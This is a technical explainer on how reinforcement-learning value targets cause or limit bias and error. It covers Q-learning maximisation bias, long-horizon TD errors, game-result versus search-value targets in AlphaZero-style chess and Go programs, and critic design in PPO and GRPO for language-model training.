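DQN is a form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the optimal value of each action in each state. Its target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

target = r₁ + γ × maximum over actions a of Q(s′, a)

where Q(s′, a) is the current estimate for action a in the next state s′. Taking the maximum makes sense if the estimates are exact. If they are noisy, the action with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error is positive.

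Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with 100 it is 2.51. This overestimate is called *maximisation bias*, and a bootstrapping learner that uses the maximum in its targets passes it on to earlier states. If fresh errors of the same size arose at every state on a long path, the overestimates would accumulate to 1.54/(1 − γ), or 154 with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

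Real cases are usually milder. The bias is proportional to the size of the errors, so it disappears in a table whose estimates become exact. It is also small when one action is clearly better than the rest. It persists when the errors persist, as they do with a constant step size or a network that cannot fit every value. Learners that can try out an overrated action will collect evidence against it. A learner restricted to recorded data cannot, and it may go on preferring an action nobody has tested. (A board-game program that trains on the results of its own search can reinforce its errors in a related way.)

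A *double estimator* removes the overestimate by using two independently trained sets of estimates. It picks the action with the highest estimate in one set and uses the other set's estimate for that action. In the example with ten actions, the errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the result averages 0, the correct value.

A double estimator can underestimate the maximum when the actions' true values differ. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 as before. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. The double estimator picks the worse action 24% of the time, so it averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. Underestimates may still be safer, since they do not lead the policy to favour untested actions.

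*Double DQN* gets a similar effect without training a second network, by using the target copy that DQN already keeps. The current network picks the action, and the copy estimates its value. Because the copy is an earlier version of the same network, the two tend to overestimate the same actions, so some of the bias remains.

### How errors add up over long tasks

Even when training doesn't diverge and the targets don't take a maximum, small errors can accumulate when each prediction depends on the next over hundreds or thousands of steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated combination lock with H states in a row. In each state, one of two actions leads to the next state and the other leads back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the lock opens, so the true values are easy to calculate.

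Deep Q-networks trained with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states had similar TD errors. Since TD error was the quantity being minimised, both versions looked equally well trained. But the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors were larger for states further from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target-network updates helped little or not at all.

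Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain how a small TD error can hide a large value error. Consider a deterministic path with no discounting. Let eₜ be the prediction at step t minus its one-step target. The true value satisfies the same equation with no gap, so subtracting one from the other gives

value error at step t = eₜ + value error at step t + 1

Repeating this to the end, where the value is known, shows that the error at any step is the sum of the gaps from that step onward. If the gaps are independent and average zero, the typical error at the start is the typical gap times √H, where H is the number of steps. Gaps of 0.1 over 10,000 steps would then give an error of about 10. If the gaps all have the same sign, as can happen when a network shrinks every prediction slightly towards zero, the error is 1,000.

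Discounting limits how much the error accumulates. With γ = 0.995 and independent gaps, the error is typically no more than ten times a single gap. A table trained to convergence on such a path has no gaps and therefore no error.

The square-root rule explains only part of what Xu and colleagues observed on their version of the lock. With perfect data, the error of one-step TD rose by three orders of magnitude as the length went from 512 to 4,096 states. If the gaps were independent and stayed the same size, having eight times as many would multiply the error by only about 2.8. The gaps must therefore have grown, or cancelled out less, on the longer locks. Long tasks seem to make each prediction harder to learn, as well as adding more predictions to the chain.

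### Whether longer targets help

An n-step target shortens the chain. *Action chunking*, which treats a sequence of h actions as a single decision, has a similar effect. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), it reduces the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With γ = 0.99 and h = 5, the factor falls from 100 to about 20.

Park and colleagues also tested longer targets on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. Standard methods levelled off well short of full success, and a network with 591 million weights did not fix this. Switching from one-step to n-step targets, with the same network, substantially improved results on many of the tasks, but none of their methods mastered all four. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, methods succeeded only if they also divided the policy's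 job into shorter subtasks, so inaccurate values were only part of the difficulty.

Longer targets introduce a bias of their own when the recorded actions are worse than those of the policy the learner wants to evaluate. An n-step target includes the rewards that followed the recorded actions, and so counts their mistakes as part of the state's value. Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula:

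(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

where L is the mean squared gap between a prediction and its n-step target, and A is the average amount by which a recorded action falls short of the desired policy. The table applies it to a task of 1,000 steps with L = 0.01 for every n.

| Average shortfall of a recorded action | Error, n = 1 | Error, n = 10 | Error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
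| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

A longer target reduces the error considerably with good recordings, but triples it with a shortfall of 0.01 per action, because the mistakes all lower the value.

The same reversal appeared in the lock experiment when Xu and colleagues replaced some of the correct actions in the recordings with wrong ones. The 64-step targets, which had been accurate on clean data, failed with any corruption, even when 88% of the 64-step recordings contained no mistake. One-step targets were unaffected. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) argues that fixed-length segments can steady learning on long tasks but can also hide a critical decision that falls inside a segment.

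Ignoring all rewards beyond a cutoff, as when episodes stop early, is worse than predicting them. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the missed reward, and therefore the loss from following the learned policy, can be arbitrarily large. An n-step target avoids this only if its final prediction accounts for those rewards.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) tries to use long recordings without copying the mistakes in them. It keeps one-step targets and uses the longer return as a check, because acting optimally from the start must be at least as good, on average, as following the recorded actions for n steps and acting optimally afterwards. It penalises predictions that violate this inequality, and reports better results than with either one-step or n-step targets.

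Xu and colleagues' method extends a target through a recorded action only if the value function gives that action at least as high a value as the best of several actions sampled from a policy that imitates the data. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, the method succeeded 74% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the method of Abraham and colleagues and 49% for plain eight-step targets. A version that always extended its targets did worst.

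The successful targets were surprisingly short, with 77% using a single step and none using more than six of the sixteen available. The method compared each recorded action with four actions sampled from the policy, so it would have extended about 20% of targets even if the recorded action were simply a fifth sample. It extended only slightly more, 23%, which suggests that avoiding bad extensions mattered more than having many long ones. The method also relies on the value function to identify bad actions, so it offers the least protection where that function is most wrong.

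### Whether classification losses help

Another approach keeps the target and changes how the network fits it. The network outputs a probability for each of a set of bins covering the range of possible values, instead of a single number, and its prediction is the mean of this distribution. The *HL-Gauss* version uses a bell curve to spread each target over neighbouring bins and trains with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of squared error.

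*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports one proposed explanation for the success of cross-entropy, that it is insensitive to the scale of the values and so gives steadier updates. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical reason. It shows that the mean absolute error of a value function controls the quality of the resulting policy better than its mean squared error does, and that cross-entropy is better aligned with mean absolute error. In the paper's experiments with linear predictors, algorithms using cross-entropy could outperform those using squared error.

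In the best-controlled comparison, *Start Classifying* (2026) trained language models and changed only the loss of the critic, the value function that judges a policy's actions during training. With the classification loss HL-Gauss, a model averaged 18.74% on five sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 15.88% with squared error. Classification alone does not explain the gain, because two other classification critics led to lower scores than squared error did. A critic with only two bins led to 15.50%, and one that put each target in a single bin without smoothing led to 14.86%.

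This experiment used λ = 1 and no discounting, so the critic learned from final outcomes. The gain came from fitting those outcomes better and is not evidence that the loss reduces bootstrapping errors. Like squared error, cross-entropy cannot correct targets whose mean is wrong. Xu and colleagues also compared methods on eight longer robot tasks, using HL-Gauss with every method. Plain 200-step targets still led to success 46% of the time, compared with 82% for the selective targets, though with a single training run per task.

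## Game results and search values in board-game programs

A chess or Go program can judge a position better by looking ahead from it. The resulting evaluation is the *search value*, usually written *q*. Either the search value or the result of the game, usually written *z*, can serve as the training target for the position, and the two often differ. Suppose a program's network evaluates a position at 0.55, a search raises this to 0.72, and the program then loses the game. Training on *q* raises the network's prediction, while training on *z* lowers it.

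Training on the search value q is a form of bootstrapping, with the same risks, because q is computed from the network's own predictions. But a one-step TD target uses a single later prediction, while q uses hundreds, many from lines of play that never occur in the game.

### How a tree search produces q

The *Alphazero Primer*, from the developers of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, explains the usual search method, *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program builds a tree of positions starting from the current one. In each *simulation*, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result; otherwise, the network evaluates the position. The program then includes this value in the running average of every position along the path.

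On the way down, the program always picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation after the move so far, P is the probability that the network's policy output gives the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with few visits, so the search also spends some simulations on moves that look poor.

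Take a search of 100 simulations from the position above. One simulation evaluates the position itself at 0.55. Eighty go through a good move, after which the evaluations average 0.8, and 19 go through a worse move, after which they average 0.4. All these numbers are from the point of view of the player about to move. The search value is the overall average:

q = (0.55 + 80 × 0.8 + 19 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.72

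### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was one of the first major successes of self-play. It learned backgammon well enough to compete with the best human players. It used TD(λ), so its targets were largely bootstrapped from its own later predictions.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, went back to using game results as value targets. Their networks have a policy output, which predicts how the search will divide its visits among the moves, and a value output v. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's loss function, which includes the term (z − v)² for the value output. Since z is the game's result, every position in a game has the same target, apart from a change of sign for the player to move. (Like AlphaGo, these programs score a loss as −1, but this report still counts it as 0.) The search chooses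 the moves and trains the policy output, but the value target does not use q.

Training on the game result z protects the value output from the network's own errors, since the rules of the game decide who won. But many positions then share one result, the same problem that made AlphaGo's first value network memorise games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that AlphaZero gets far fewer independent value targets than policy targets, which can slow the training of the value output and therefore the improvement of the policy.

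### Exploratory moves bias the result

A game's result is an unbiased sample of a position's value only under the policy that played the game. In a tournament, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, to vary its games, it adds random noise to the search at the root and picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. In the example, it would play the worse move 19 times in 99 during training. If the evaluations of 0.8 and 0.4 are right and no later move is exploratory, the training results average 0.72, a bias of −0.08 relative to the position's tournament value of 0.8.

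TD-Gammon had less need for exploratory moves because the dice varied its games. Chess and Go have no dice, so all the variety has to come from the players.

A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the program departs from its preferred move. At a temperature of 1, each move's probability is proportional to its visits. At 0.5, it is proportional to the square of its visits, and the program plays the worse move only 5% of the time. The lower temperature cuts the bias to about −0.02 but makes the training games more alike.

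The bias can build up over a game. Suppose a position is winning only if the player finds ten precise moves in a row. The program always finds them in a tournament, but plays each one with probability 0.95 in training. The training results then average 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for a position that is worth 1. The opponent explores too, and the effects partly cancel when both sides have as much to lose from a mistake. The game result is most misleading in sharp positions, where a slip would lose the game for one side but not the other.

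*A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions such as steering angles, describes the full return as unbiased but high in variance. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, describe the same target as biased. Both descriptions are correct, because the return is an unbiased estimate of the exploring policy's value but a biased estimate of the value of the greedy policy used in tournaments.

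### Four targets from one game

After a training game, the program has the moves it played and the search tree it built before each move. Willemsen and colleagues use both to define a family of targets with three settings: how many moves to follow in the actual game, how many to follow in the search tree, and whether to use the average over a branch of the tree or a single evaluation. They compare four of these targets.

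- The *AlphaZero* target is z. It follows the actual game to the end.
- *Soft-Z* is q, the average over the whole search from the position.
- The *A0C* target moves one step down the tree, to the most visited move, and takes the average over the simulations that went through it.
- *A0GB*, short for AlphaZero with greedy backups, keeps following the most visited move until it reaches the edge of the tree or the end of the game. The target is the network's evaluation there, or the result if the game is over.

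The table gives their ratings of bias and variance, with the values from the example. Bias here means the bias from exploration.

| Target | Value in the example | Exploration bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1 or 0, averaging 0.72 | High | High |
| Soft-Z | 0.72 | Highest of the three search targets | Lowest |
| A0C | 0.80 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| A0GB | One evaluation, somewhere near 0.8 | Lowest | Highest of the three search targets |

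Soft-Z averages over the most simulations, but some of them include moves that the program would not play. A0C leaves out only the exploration at the root. A0GB leaves out all exploration but relies on a single evaluation. Its choice of moves also becomes less reliable towards the edge of the tree, where each position has had only a few visits. A tournament program would run a full new search at each of those positions.

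The ratings do not account for errors in the network, which Willemsen and colleagues treat as a separate and temporary source of bias. All three search targets contain these errors, and A0GB has no other values to average them with. Willemsen and colleagues also suggest that A0GB may overestimate values for the same reason as Q-learning, because it follows the moves that scored best in a noisy search.

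### A corridor where slips are expensive

Willemsen and colleagues first tested the targets on a single-player problem designed to expose exploration bias. The learner starts at one end of a corridor of length 8 and can move up, down or right. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 0.1. Leaving the corridor ends the episode with a reward of 0 on one side and −1 on the other. The best policy is to keep moving right, which gives every square a value of 0.1.

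Now suppose that the learner tries to move right but steps out on each side 5% of the time. The last square before the goal is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.04, and the square before that is worth 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.014. From there and from every earlier square, it looks better to leave at once and collect 0. A learner that trains on the results of such episodes will correctly conclude that the corridor isn't worth walking with these slips, so it will never learn that the corridor is worth walking without them.

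The experiment used a table instead of a neural network, so a failure to represent the values could not have affected the results. Each version played 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move. Only A0GB learned a greedy policy that moved right in every state, and it also had the highest value estimate in every state.

The targets also changed which states the learner visited. Training with z reached state 7, near the goal, 14 times in the 40,000 games. Soft-Z reached it 43 times, A0C 106 times and A0GB 540 times. A learner that undervalues the corridor seldom enters it, so it collects little evidence to correct its estimate.

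### Connect Four and Breakthrough

The board games gave a different ranking. Willemsen and colleagues trained neural networks on Connect Four and on Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece to the opposite edge of the board. They again used 100 simulations per move, and they updated the network every 500 games. They measured progress in Connect Four by matches against a tree search with no network, and in Breakthrough by matches against an AlphaZero program trained on 50,000 games.

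In both games, training on z was significantly slower than training on any of the three search targets and led to worse final performance, even though the exploration settings had been chosen by testing them with z. The three search targets differed little from one another.

Soft-Z nearly tied with A0GB even though it keeps much of the exploration bias in z, which suggests that reducing noise mattered more than removing that bias in these games. Willemsen and colleagues consider this possible because, with limited computation and small networks, all the programs may have been too far from the best policy for the remaining bias to matter. They also mention that limited tuning may have held all three back to a similar level.

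Another experiment does show an effect of exploration. Programs trained on 25,000 games of Connect Four at various temperatures, then all played greedily against a tree search with 5,000 simulations. The results depended less on the temperature with A0GB than with z. A program that trains on A0GB can therefore explore more without spoiling its targets.

Willemsen and colleagues propose another target but did not test it. The program would follow the actual game until the first exploratory move, then follow the search tree. The target would use the game's result whenever the rest of the game contained no exploratory moves.

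### Search as a teacher

The developers of Leela Chess Zero considered training on q in 2018. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, Cyanogenoid compares this to *knowledge distillation*, a standard way to strengthen a small student network by training it to match the outputs of a stronger teacher network instead of the labels in the data. The teacher's estimate for a position is less noisy than the label, which is a single result.

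Cyanogenoid tested distillation on a fixed collection of chess games, using a teacher with 40 blocks of layers and a student with 10. The student's move-prediction loss was 1.546, compared with 1.591 for a network of the same size trained without a teacher and 1.496 for the teacher. The student thus closed almost half the gap between the other two networks, and its value error was also about halfway between theirs.

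A program that trains itself has no larger network to learn from, but its own search can provide the training targets because the network is stronger with a search of 800 positions than without one. On this interpretation, the search value q is a weighted average of 800 predictions, and training on q helps the network gain the benefit of the search in a single evaluation.

The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its teacher was a separate, fixed network. When the teacher is the student's own search, the student's errors can become its training targets. Cyanogenoid worries that a feedback loop could drive q to nonsensical values, and that the search could miss consequences beyond its depth. The proposed remedy is to train on the average of q and z, following experiments by developers at Oracle.

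A simple model shows why including z helps. Suppose the network overestimates a whole class of positions by e, and every position the search reaches belongs to that class. Averaging 800 evaluations does nothing to reduce an error they all share. Suppose also that the search adds another 0.01, because it prefers moves the network overrates. If the target gives q a weight of w and the rest goes to unbiased results, then after each round of training

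new error = w × (e + 0.01)

With w = 1, the error grows by 0.01 every round until it reaches the limit of the scale. It settles at 0.09 with w = 0.9 and at 0.01 with w = 0.5. Giving game results even a small weight therefore stops the growth, but leaves a larger error than an equal blend. Real searches are less prone to this error near the end of a game, where many simulations reach finished games and q includes actual results.

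### Bootstrapping without a deep search

Two studies from 2026 compared the game result z with bootstrapped targets that need no tree search. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) computes targets by looking only one move ahead. The target for a position is the evaluation after the best available move, according to a copy of the network that stays fixed while the program collects data. The program makes a random move 30% of the time, which would badly distort the results if z were the target. With the one-move target, the random moves affect which positions the program reaches but not how it labels them, because the label is always computed from the best move.

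They compared this method with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and seven-by-seven Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Exact solvers supplied the true values. The one-move targets gave a lower value error in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. The method combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, a combination known as the deadly triad because it can make value estimates diverge, but none of its 20 training runs diverged.

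In direct matches, the one-move program scored −0.09 against the 512-simulation AlphaZero in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 to 1. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

Lower noise explains only part of the lower value error. The solvers give the value under perfect play, which is what the one-move target is meant to estimate. AlphaZero's results estimate the value under a policy that explores, so part of its measured error is exploration bias. But when Boige and colleagues replaced the values in AlphaZero's search with the better ones, keeping its policy output, the program also made fewer mistakes against the solver.

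They hypothesize that the errors did not grow because an overestimate for the player to move becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so errors may alternate in sign and partly cancel. This could not apply to every kind of error, since a network that always overrates White's chances would pass on the same mistake at each step.

In Othello and nine-by-nine Go, which are too large for the solvers, the one-move program lost to MiniZero, an established AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better with the one-move program's values than with its own. Deep search therefore still helped choose moves in these games, although the one-move program had learned good values without it.

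Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used λ-returns, which mix later predictions with the game result z. They first measured bias and variance in nine-by-nine Go with an already trained network. Raising λ reduced the squared bias but increased the variance. Their sum was smallest at an intermediate λ rather than at λ = 1, where the target is z.

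They then trained programs with λ = 0.88 on five board games. Learning was worse with λ = 0 or λ = 1, especially in nine-by-nine Go and Hex. At λ = 0.88, the game's result has a weight of less than 1% in the target when 40 moves are left. The full method learned about four times as efficiently as the best AlphaZero variant they tested, but it also updates its policy differently, so only the comparison between values of λ isolates the effect of the target.

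### What the strongest programs do

The open-source programs that lead in Go and chess have settled on different targets.

#### KataGo

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) trained the Go program KataGo on the game result z and looked for ways to learn more from it. He describes the value target as "one noisy binary result per entire game". With a fixed amount of computation, a program could get more results by searching less on each move, but the policy output needs large searches to learn from.

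Wu's solution is to vary the size of the search. At first, KataGo ran a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and a fast search of 100 on the others, and it recorded only the full-search positions for training. This averages 225 simulations per turn, so the same computation yields about 2.7 times as many games as searching fully on every turn, with only a third fewer recorded positions. In his comparisons, varying the search size did better than various fixed sizes.

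The fast searches also run without exploration noise. Wu says this is to make play on those turns as strong as possible, but it also makes most of the moves that determine z closer to tournament play.

KataGo gets more information from each game by predicting the final score and the final owner of every point on the board, as well as the winner. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership targets show where the error occurred, which the result alone does not. These targets come from the same game as z and so are no more independent than it is, but Wu found that they noticeably improved learning, even late in training.

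#### Leela Chess Zero

Leela's value output also learns from results. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes its training target as the final outcome of the game, and in *Chessformer* (2026) the output predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) reported using a main value target and several auxiliary targets. Leela Chess Zero's settings for a 2024 championship match against Stockfish select a value output called "winner", which, judging by its name, is the one that predicts results.

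The recent networks learn from stored games instead of playing new ones. For *Chessformer*, the developers took games from a self-play run of April 2024 and kept only those played after the program's strength had levelled off. This reduces the problem of a changing policy, because all the results come from players of similar strength. The new network became stronger than the one that generated the games. The developers trained its policy output on the search and its value output on the game results, so the stored games provided more information than the old network's own evaluations.

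Leela can train on noisy targets because it has so many games. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, over 3,000 times as many as AlphaGo's first value network had. They saw no overfitting and think the size of the dataset is the likely reason.

#### Stockfish

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess engine, uses a small network that runs very fast and a different kind of search. Each of its training positions comes with both a search score and the result of the game. The training code converts the score to an estimated result between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

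target = λ × search-based win estimate + (1 − λ) × result

In Stockfish's code, a λ of 1 means ignoring game results, whereas in TD(λ), where λ is a different parameter, it means training on results only. If the search estimate is 0.7 and the program loses, the target is 0.7 with λ = 1, 0.525 with λ = 0.75, and 0 with λ = 0. The code can also change λ steadily during training, for example to begin with search estimates and bring in results later.

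The preferred value of λ has varied. *Pytorch NNUE training*, by xr_a_y, quotes a report from November 2020 that all the early runs of this code used λ = 1. In *NNUE — Newbie Questions*, a forum discussion between jdart and Witek about two years later, jdart reports using 0.75 for the chess engine Arasan and believes Stockfish was still using 1.

The code also lets the developers raise the error to a power other than 2, in which case the network does not learn to predict the mean of its targets. This matters more when results have a large weight. With a power of 2.5 and results as the only targets, the best prediction for a position that wins 60% of the time is about 0.57. With λ = 1, similar positions have similar targets, so the power changes the prediction much less.

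### How much weight the search value deserves

The best blend depends on how wrong the search value is and how many results the learner can average. Suppose q differs from the true value by a fixed amount b, and the learner also has the average of n independent results, each with variance v. It gives q a weight of w and the average result a weight of 1 − w. The blend then has a bias of wb and a variance of (1 − w)²v/n, so

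mean squared error = w²b² + (1 − w)²v/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wb² = (1 − w)v/n, and therefore

best w = (v/n) / (v/n + b²)

The table applies this to a position that the program wins 60% of the time (v = 0.24) and whose search value is off by 0.1.

| Results averaged (n) | Best weight on q | Error of the blend | Error of q alone | Error of the results alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
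| 1 | 0.96 | 0.0096 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0071 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 0.01 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

With a single result, the blend is only 4% better than q alone, but z can be more useful in training than this figure suggests. A network in effect averages over similar positions, so the relevant n is the number of independent games that inform its prediction. A program with a few thousand games may have a small n for most positions, and one with hundreds of millions may have a large n for many of them. This fits Leela's success with game results and the advantage of search values in the small experiments on Connect Four and Breakthrough, although those programs differ in many other ways.

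The weight on q should fall as game results accumulate, unless the search improves quickly enough to keep b small. If every target gives q a weight of 0.75, the network's predictions converge to a value that is off by 0.75b, however many games it trains on. With b = 0.1, the error is 0.075.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The results are independent and have the right mean. Positions from the same game count as one result, and exploratory moves shift the mean.
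- All the positions that the network averages over have the same value and the same search error b. If part of the error varies independently from one position to the next, averaging reduces that part too, and q deserves more weight.
- The error b stays fixed. In self-play, q changes with the network, and a feedback loop can make b larger.
- The learner knows b and v. It can estimate v from the results, but finding b requires some independent evidence about the true value.

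When exploration biases the results by c, the blend has a bias of wb + (1 − w)c. If b and c have opposite signs, the biases can cancel. For example, if q is 0.1 too high and the results average 0.05 too low, a weight of one third on q removes the bias. If b and c have the same sign, no blend can have a smaller bias than the less biased target, and with enough games the learner should use that target alone.

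## Value estimates in language-model training

A language model that learns to solve mathematics problems by trial and error also needs value targets. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, called the *prefix*, and the action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. As in board games, the only reward is for the outcome, which an automatic checker scores as 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The reward is usually not discounted, so if the checker makes no mistakes, the value of a prefix is the probability that the model gets the right answer when it continues from there.

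Generation only appends tokens, so each prefix can be reached in only one way. Once two answers to the same problem differ, they never share a prefix again, even if both later reach the same equation. This removes the advantage that TD learning has with a table of values. The pooling coefficient, the ratio of TD's error to Monte Carlo's, is exactly 1 here because every visit to a longer prefix has already passed through the shorter one. Any gain from a critic has to come from a network that generalises across prefixes, for example by detecting the same mistake in two differently worded solutions.

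### How PPO and GRPO score an answer

The two best-known training methods, PPO and GRPO, let the model write answers and then adjust the probability of each token in proportion to its estimated advantage, but they estimate the advantage differently.

*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) trains a critic, usually a second network about as large as the model, and computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation. When λ = 1, a token's advantage is the outcome minus the critic's value for the prefix before the token. When λ = 0, it is the change in the critic's value from before the token to after it. PPO also clips its updates to remove the incentive to change a token's probability too far at once.

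Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so every token of a right answer gets +0.625 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.375. GRPO then divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation, a step that the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls replacing the critic a purely reward-side substitution, since PPO's clipping rule stays the same.

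The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of a single state, the problem before the model has written anything. It contains no information about where an answer went right or wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show an answer in which a correct step is followed by the false claim that "the only solution is x=0". They sampled continuations from before and after the claim, and the success rate fell by 0.992. Suppose that the value was about 0.99 at every step before the claim and about 0 afterwards, that the critic is exact, and that the model solves this problem 60% of the time. The advantages are then:

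| Method | Correct steps before the claim | The false claim | Steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without dividing | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| PPO with λ = 1 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| PPO with λ = 0 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |

With λ = 1, even a perfect critic removes the penalty only from the steps after the mistake. The correct steps before it still receive a penalty in this answer, which is offset only by other answers where the same kind of steps lead to success. Bootstrapping singles out the mistake immediately, but only if the critic's value estimate drops at that step.

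### Wrong baselines and wrong bootstraps

A *baseline* is a number subtracted from the outcome to reduce noise. It need not be accurate for the policy's average update to be right. The policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, is the average of (R − b) × ∇log π(a), where R is the outcome, b the baseline and π(a) the probability of the chosen token. Since π(a)∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), the baseline contributes

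b × sum over tokens of ∇π(a) = b × ∇(sum of all probabilities) = b × ∇1 = 0

For example, a prefix might have two possible next tokens, each with probability 1/2. If the model succeeds 80% of the time after the first token and 40% after the second, the prefix has a value of 0.6. A single parameter raises the log-odds of the first token. The true gradient is 0.1, and the table shows the gradient estimate from one sampled answer.

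| Advantage estimate | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Outcome − 0.6 (exact baseline) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Outcome − 0.9 (poor baseline) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Bootstrapped, critic exact (0.8 and 0.4) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped, critic flat (0.6 and 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped, critic reversed (0.5 and 0.7) | −0.05 | 0 |

Sampling more answers averages out the extra noise from a poor baseline, but it does not help with a poor bootstrapped estimate, which can stop learning or send it in the wrong direction.

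Bias can enter separately through the critic's target and through the policy's gradient. A critic whose target includes its own predictions may stay wrong, but the policy's gradient will still be unbiased if the policy uses λ = 1. Training the critic on outcomes gives its target the right mean, but any error that remains in the critic will bias the policy's gradient when λ is below 1.

The cancellation requires that the baseline not depend on the token being judged. A critic that reads only the text before the token meets this condition. GRPO's average breaks it slightly, since each answer counts towards its own baseline, but in a group of G answers this only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/G (before dividing by the standard deviation). Other violations harm training more. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, predict the baseline from the model's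 internal activations while it writes an answer. The trained model averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics tests when the activations came from the answer being scored, and 50.1% when they came from a second, independent answer to the same problem. Activations from a finished answer partly reveal how good it is, so a baseline based on them subtracts some of the credit a good answer should get.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that a critic's errors may not cancel out within one batch of answers and can change which updates PPO clips.

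### Training the critic on outcomes and the policy on a blend

PPO implementations have often used the same λ for the critic's target and the policy's advantages. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested using a different λ for each. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a success rate of nearly 100%.

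Ordinary PPO collapsed even with λ = 1. Training became stable when the clipping rule was changed to limit the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again. Qi and colleagues kept this setting as a stress test because it lets the critic's errors into the policy's gradient. They then looked for ways to improve the critic enough to keep training stable.

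One problem was that the critic could predict values below 0 or above 1, which no probability of success can have. Restricting its output to that range helped. Another was the critic's target. They measured the critic's fit by its *explained variance*:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (target − prediction) / variance of target

An explained variance of 1 means the critic fits its targets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. With λ = 0.99 in the target, explained variance quickly approached 1, but training remained unstable.

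A critic can have a high explained variance on a bootstrapped target without predicting outcomes well, because the target consists mostly of the critic's own earlier predictions. With λ = 0.99, the outcome has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, a thousand tokens before the end of an answer. With λ = 0, the target is the critic's prediction one token later. If the critic's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prefixes and typically change by 0.01 from one token to the next, its explained variance on that target is 1 − 0.01²/0.3², or about 0.999, even if the predictions are unrelated to which answers are right.

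Qi and colleagues therefore set λ = 1 for the critic, which made the outcome its training target, and kept λ = 0.99 for the policy. Training became faster and more stable. The explained variance, now measured against outcomes, fell to a plausible level.

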